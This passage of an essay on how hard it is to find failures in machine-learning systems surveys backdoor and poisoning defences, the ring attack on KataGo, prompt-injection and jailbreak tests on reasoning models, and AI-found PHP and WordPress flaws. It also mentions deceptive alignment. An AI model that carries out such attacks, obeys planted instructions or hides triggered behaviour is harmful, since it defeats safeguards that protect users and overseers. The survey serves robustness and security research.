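Fixed steps work badly if errors are rare, because the probability starts close to zero and a few unlucky values can wipe it out. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, solved this by measuring steps as ratios. Each change now raises the logarithm of the probability by at least λ, and each untouched value lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. The logarithm has to rise by ln(1/μ) in total, so the expected number of changes *T* satisfies

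$$\lambda T-\frac{n\lambda^2}{2}\le\ln\frac1\mu,\qquad\text{and the best λ gives}\qquad T\le\sqrt{2n\ln\frac1\mu}.$$

For 150,528 values and an error rate of 1%, that is about 1,180 changes, less than 1% of the values. For an error rate of one in a million, it is about 2,040. These figures assume that the attacker knows the probabilities exactly. A real attacker has to estimate them, which takes longer when errors are rarer, but the number of changes stays within a constant factor of the smallest number that concentration guarantees.

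Etesami and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of errors, any attacker that tests only inputs close to the original needs exponentially many tests, even though a suitable error lies nearby. Their attacker succeeds because it also tests inputs far away.

These attacks don't contradict the signature construction, because the two results make different assumptions.

| | Signature construction | Attack from concentration |
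|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Specially designed, with a signature that depends on the rest of the input | Any source that draws every value independently |
| Classifier | One built for the task | Any classifier with enough errors |
| Errors before the attack | Any share, including none | At least a share that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/*n* |
| What counts as a failure | An answer other than the original's label, without an alarm | An answer other than the altered input's own true label |
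| Allowed change | A fixed share of the encoded key's length | About √*n* values |

Etesami and colleagues extend their attack to sources in which later values depend on earlier ones, but this requires the source to redraw the later values after each change. An attacker who holds a finished signed picture can't ask for a new signature.

Photographs fit neither set of assumptions, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other and the images carry no cryptographic signature. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

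### Attackers and defenders with different budgets

Real attackers have limited computing power, but they aren't restricted to what theorists call efficient computation. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study the case where one side has about the square of the other's computing power. The attacker may submit any input, and the defender may flag inputs that look suspicious. They proved that for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, there is a single attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, using inputs the defender can't tell from natural ones, or a single defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power, or both. For example, if the larger side has 10²⁰ steps of computation, the result requires the smaller side to have well under 10¹⁰.

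The proof treats the contest as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes a small number of methods, and whichever side the game favours can run its mixture within the larger budget. The theorem doesn't establish which side wins for photographs, and its guarantees are weak. With one choice of settings, it guarantees only that the defence either gets at most 54% of the attacker's inputs wrong or flags attacks and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.1 percentage points.

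Gluch and colleagues also constructed a task with many valid answers per question, where a defender benefits from computing more after seeing the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat every fixed model trained with a given amount of computation, but a defender who uses roughly the square root of that amount to answer can resist. This is a reason to consider how much the defender computes for each answer, as well as how much the attacker computes to find a failure, when judging a system.

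### Recognising a hidden trigger when it arrives

The bad inputs discussed so far have been accidents, but whoever supplies a model could also plant one. Inspecting the finished model may not reveal it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes proofs that telling such a model from a clean one can be computationally infeasible.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. The defender doesn't have to find the planted input, called the trigger, but only to recognise it when it arrives. For a given class of functions with answers 0 and 1, the game runs as follows:

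1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. The trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the class, which must disagree with *f* on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs labelled by it, then has to say which case it is.

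A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The defender needs the trigger to be random and unknown to the attacker when the attacker chooses *f*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an *f* that outputs 1 on it and an *f*\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

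If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends almost entirely on *v*, the VC dimension of the class. The highest possible confidence is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(v\varepsilon)\big),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by the suspect function, uses them to predict the answer on the input in question, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. A batch that size has at most about a 20% chance of including an input on which *f*\* differs from *f*, so most batches show only the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes a majority vote.

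If *v* = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a confidence of about 98.5% after enough votes. If ε is much larger than 1/*v*, the defence fails, because the class is flexible enough that a function's outputs on other inputs may give no information about its output on the trigger. VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights, so for a large neural network this guarantee covers only extremely rare changes.

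### What an efficient defender can do

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm can replace it, so any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, as long as the planted changes are rare enough. The converse is false, which they show in an idealised model of computation with a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find an *f*\* close enough to *f*, and defence is trivial.

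Christiano and colleagues' most negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size, which can perform any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Under cryptographic assumptions, for every efficient defender there is an attacker in this class against which it can't do noticeably better than guessing. A defence that works for all large neural networks is therefore unlikely to exist. But the result covers the worst case, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the functions used in their proof.

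Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the bits of its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the tests applied to an input and reject it if there were too many.

For example, suppose that a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and that the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A leaf reached after *k* questions covers one input in 2ᵏ. If the original tree answers the trigger after *k* questions and the altered tree after *k′*, the two trees disagree on at least one input in 2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′, so *k* + *k′* must be at least 40. The original tree needs 20 or more questions on fewer than one random input in 1,000, because at most 1,000 leaves lie that deep and each covers at most one input in 2²⁰. The altered tree therefore almost always needs more than 20 questions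 on the trigger. A defender who rejects every answer that takes 20 or more questions is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, whichever tree is used.

This check takes no longer than running the tree once. It is what Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence, which examines how a function computes its answer instead of comparing its answers on other inputs. Such defences can be hard to design. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a planted error on a single input, but no gate in the formula ever receives an unusual combination of values, so looking for rare activity at individual gates would miss the error. It is also unknown whether shallow circuits, a much narrower class than all polynomial-size circuits, are efficiently defendable.

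Christiano and colleagues study triggers as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well only when it detects signs of training. They note that the comparison is flawed because the trigger in their game is chosen at random, and there is no reason to expect the signs a trained system relies on to be random. Defences that learn a replacement function may also produce another deceptive system, since learning produced the first one. However, a developer has the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

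### Using what the defender knows

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows how much it can help a defender to know the training process. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples, and wants it to misbehave on every input that satisfies a secret rule. The model then has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples of the rule as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it, so the attacker cannot install a rule that such a defender could not learn.

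Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a cryptographically hard problem. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. It also assumes the defender already has examples of triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice.

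A defender may be able to remove failures without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that no one can see. Their example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *N* but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses *P* to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the results. Repeating this with new values of *u* and taking a majority vote makes errors rare, because no single wrong answer can decide the result.

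The same idea works for a machine learning model if the true labels are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the input. The defender assumes nothing about the model that they can't verify, and the protection holds even if the attacker chooses which input to target. Randomized smoothing doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker who controls the model could corrupt its answers for all the images near a given picture. But the labels of photographs aren't known to have a simple algebraic form, so nobody can yet apply the method to recognising a cat. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* also points out that such methods don't show how to train a well-behaved classifier in the first place.

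## What it has cost to find failures in practice

Cryptographers' assumptions about hard problems don't apply to ordinary trained networks. Anyone who defines a network's security by how hard its failures are to find therefore has to measure that difficulty directly, by having someone search for failures and recording how much effort it takes.

### Paying people to break a text classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this on a deliberately simple task that Christiano had proposed (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A smaller model, the classifier, rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury to a character. A failure was a passage that people judged to introduce an injury but the classifier accepted. The searchers had no perturbation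 budget and could write whatever they liked.

The searchers were paid contractors who could type in a passage and see the classifier's score. Some also had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. Redwood retrained the classifier on about 19,000 passages from three rounds of attacks, then compared how long contractors took to find a failure before and after. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

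| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, but the tool cut that time by more than a third. Breaking the adversarially trained classifier with the tool took only slightly longer than breaking the original without it.

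Random testing would have shown no improvement. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. A tester would have to read about 50,000 random passages to find one miss, while a contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes.

The training generalised to some extent. Later classifiers caught most of the passages that had beaten earlier ones. Passages that beat the final classifier usually beat its predecessors too, so the training had added few new failures. The remaining failures were also milder. In the worst of ten passages that beat the original classifier, a character has lost a hand, while in the worst of ten that beat the final one, the reader has to infer that a character's father has died.

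Redwood's researchers nevertheless later called the results somewhat weak and said their first announcement had been too positive. They had wanted a system with no catastrophic failures at all, but a contractor could still find one in under half an hour. Raising that time from 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve more doublings, and the experiment doesn't show that later doublings would be as easy as this one.

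Even the 26-minute figure depends on who was searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-defended classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found examples with clearer injuries, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Redwood's classifier had only 304 million weights, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability. If so, a much more capable system might have few failures. The board game Go is a good test of this because the best programs are far stronger than any person.

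In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the research began, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches through possible continuations. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

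Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights or compute gradients through it, and during a game it could only make legal moves. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a data-centre chip), just under 14% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

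The attacker does not play Go well. It draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones.

Human players don't share this weakness. Amateurs beat the attacking program, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. An amateur in KataGo's position would capture the small group inside the ring before the ring was in danger.

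The failure took much more effort to find than to repeat. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He could win even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

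Before they found the ring, the researchers had found an attack that took only 20 GPU-days of compute. It beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. A hand-written rule stopped that attack completely, and the researchers discovered the ring when they looked for attacks again with the rule in place. The second attack took about a hundred times as much compute to find, but it also worked against a much stronger version of KataGo.

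### What three defences achieved in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the blind spot. They call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do substantially better. This definition applies the human-referenced idea of failure to a system that acts, and a program can meet it even if it loses to a stronger player.

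KataGo's developer had already tried one defence. From December 2022, some of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version using 32 search steps per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions.

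For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the ring was hard to detect for a network that builds its evaluation from small patches of the board.

| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's training, in GPU-days | As a share of the program's own training | Games the attacker won |
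|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |
| The same | 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% | 42% |
| The same, with a newly trained attacker | 512 | 1,401 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% | 78% |

(The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

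The defences made attacks harder to train and less reliable. After nine rounds, an attacker with more than three times the original training won fewer than half its games against a program searching deeply. But the defended program was easy to beat when it searched less. The newly trained attacker took less training than the original one and won 81% of games at 512 search steps, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman, though it won 4% at 4,096 steps. The nine rounds also left the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo of 2022.

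The vision transformer had the same blind spot, so the convolutional design was not its cause. The 467% in the last row is high mostly because the transformer had received so little training, 563 GPU-days. The attack used about as much compute as the original attack.

Each defended program usually won more than 95% of games against an attack it had already seen if it searched a few hundred steps per move. It then lost to a variant that a person would hardly distinguish from that attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An attacker trained with 6% of the computation used to train the December 2023 version of KataGo exploited this blunder to win 91% of games against that version at 512 steps per move.

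In the nine-round defence, producing new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if developers could generate attacks with less computation and train on many more of them.

Researchers suspect that the blind spot comes from how these Go programs learn. KataGo improves by playing against itself, so when it misses the danger to a ring of stones, its opponent misses it too and never exploits the mistake. More self-play can then make a program better in the positions it usually reaches while leaving it helpless in those it never reaches. A program with superhuman skill at Go can therefore still make mistakes that an amateur would avoid.

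The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024. By then the developer had added positions from two of their earlier attacks to its training, but their next attacker still won more than half its games. A 2026 version may well be harder to beat, but these tests can't show how much harder.

### Giving a language model more time to reason

KataGo was harder to beat when it searched longer before moving. Language models can also do more work before they answer, by writing out intermediate reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the models harder to attack. They varied both the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and the attacker's effort, without training the models on the attacks.

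Extra reasoning usually helped the model resist attacks when the right behaviour was clear. In some tests, an attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem. In others, a web page contained planted instructions that the model was supposed to ignore. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases it rose first, apparently because a model that reasons very little can't carry out the attacker's instructions either.

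More reasoning did little to prevent failures on requests where the rules were unclear. The attacker could find a version of the request that the model's policy arguably allowed, and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the program that graded its answers. If judges can't agree on which answers are failures, the effort needed to find one isn't well defined.

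The study also had forty experienced testers try to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so the increase was not steady. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks. Attacks found at other levels worked 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% when tried at the highest.

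That is about a doubling, as in Redwood's experiment, but the developer got it without any attack data and can increase it by paying for more computation. Longer reasoning also helped in nearly all tasks against a white-box attacker, who could optimise part of the model's input with gradients, but a strong enough attack still often worked. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, which removed the protection.

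*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model already has some robustness, for example from adversarial training. Its experiments included white-box attacks on images. Less robust models benefited when the researchers reduced the attacker's budget. Longer reasoning therefore looks more like a supplement to adversarial training than a replacement for it.

### How long experts take to get past safeguards

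The most prominent official figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The Institute's experts test companies' safeguards against misuse of language models by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many different requests it should refuse.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to get past the second's. The report calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

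For someone trying to misuse these systems, the second was clearly much harder to break. But the ratio overstates how much harder it had become to discover a failure. On the first system, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so someone else had done most of the searching. On the second, the expert had to develop a new method. Similarly, in the Go research, discovering the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but one strong player could exploit it after studying the games.

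Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. The Institute often got answers to other kinds of harmful request much more easily, and simple, widely available methods worked on some recent systems. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they don't show how long the same experts would need to jailbreak models from late 2026.

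As in Go, greater ability did not make models robust. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

### When a better searcher arrives

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR AI argued that most major operating systems almost certainly contained flaws that would give a remote attacker full control, but that most attackers could not find one. Machine learning systems, by comparison, were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit, it said.

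Such a judgement can go out of date, as the example of PHP shows. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use this programming language. In 2024, experts from the security firm Quarkslab read and tested its code in a two-month review, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The budget was limited, so they examined only the most critical parts. They reported 27 vulnerabilities but judged the code favourably overall, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*.

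In October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them had been known since the time of the 2024 audit. The maintainers couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and the work kept stalling because nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on someone else's server. In August 2026, after reviews using AI tools, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made their full impact clear. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

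AI should get only part of the credit for the work on the two PHP flaws. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Calif used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of them. People had known about one of the flaws for two years but lacked a way to exploit it. Still, several teams with similar tools reached the same result within months, which suggests that the search had become much easier for anyone who had those tools.

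Greig doesn't report what the PHP search cost, but the cost of a similar search has been reported. In 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave the source code of WordPress, a popular system for running websites, to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the model, running as at most four agents, found a critical flaw and a working attack in just over ten hours, for about $25. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, a human researcher would have needed weeks or months, and brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for a flaw of this kind.

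A broker would pay 20,000 times the reported cost of $25, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The $25 covers the computation for one successful run, but not the researchers' time or any similar searches that found nothing. If only one run in a hundred succeeded, the computation would cost $2,500 per flaw, which is still very cheap.

Defenders also benefit when flaws become easier to find, if they search before attackers do. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. But a fix protects only the systems that install it, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive one.

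Developers of machine learning systems gain less from finding a failure than developers of conventional software do. A software patch can completely remove a flaw from every machine that installs it. Training KataGo on one form of the ring attack stopped that form, but closely related forms still worked.

### How to state a search-cost claim

Anyone who claims that failures are hard to find should say who searched, with what access, for how long and when. FAR AI's statement about operating systems was reasonable for most human attackers in 2023. A reader in late 2026 who isn't told the searcher and the date could take it as a claim about AI models that can search code for ten hours at a time.

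The description of the searcher should include skills and tools, since Redwood's own researchers found worse failures than its contractors did. Access means whether the searcher could see only answers, or also scores, source code or weights. The time should include unsuccessful attempts, and the report should say whether the searcher discovered the failure or reused a known one. It should also state how much computation the system spent on each answer, because the same Go program can lose 81% of its games at one setting and 4% at another. For Redwood's classifier, a complete claim might read:

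In 2022, paid contractors took an average of 26 minutes to write a passage that a classifier accepted but other people judged injurious. The contractors could see the classifier's score and use a word-replacement tool.

A successful search gives only an upper limit on the resources needed to find a failure, because a better method might have found it with fewer. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has an automatic limit of this kind. Anyone can train a copy of a program with the resources used to train the original, and the copy will win half its games against the original. An attack is therefore interesting only if it takes far fewer resources than training a copy.

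A search that finds nothing can support a lower limit, but only for similar searchers. Suppose a team finds failures at random at a constant rate, once every *m* hours on average. The chance that it finds none in *T* hours is

$$e^{-T/m}.$$

If a team searches for *T* hours without finding a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the same team would need at least about *T*/3 hours on average to find one. For a search of 300 hours, that is at least 100 hours. The calculation assumes a constant rate of discovery, but real searchers learn as they go, so the rate may rise. It also does not apply to a team with better tools.

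The date matters most when a developer uses the difficulty of an attack as a reason to delay a fix. PHP's maintainers knew of no way to exploit the older flaw in 2024, but by August 2026 they did. A developer who relies on a search-cost figure should repeat the search whenever a substantially better searcher becomes available, before attackers have had much time to use it.
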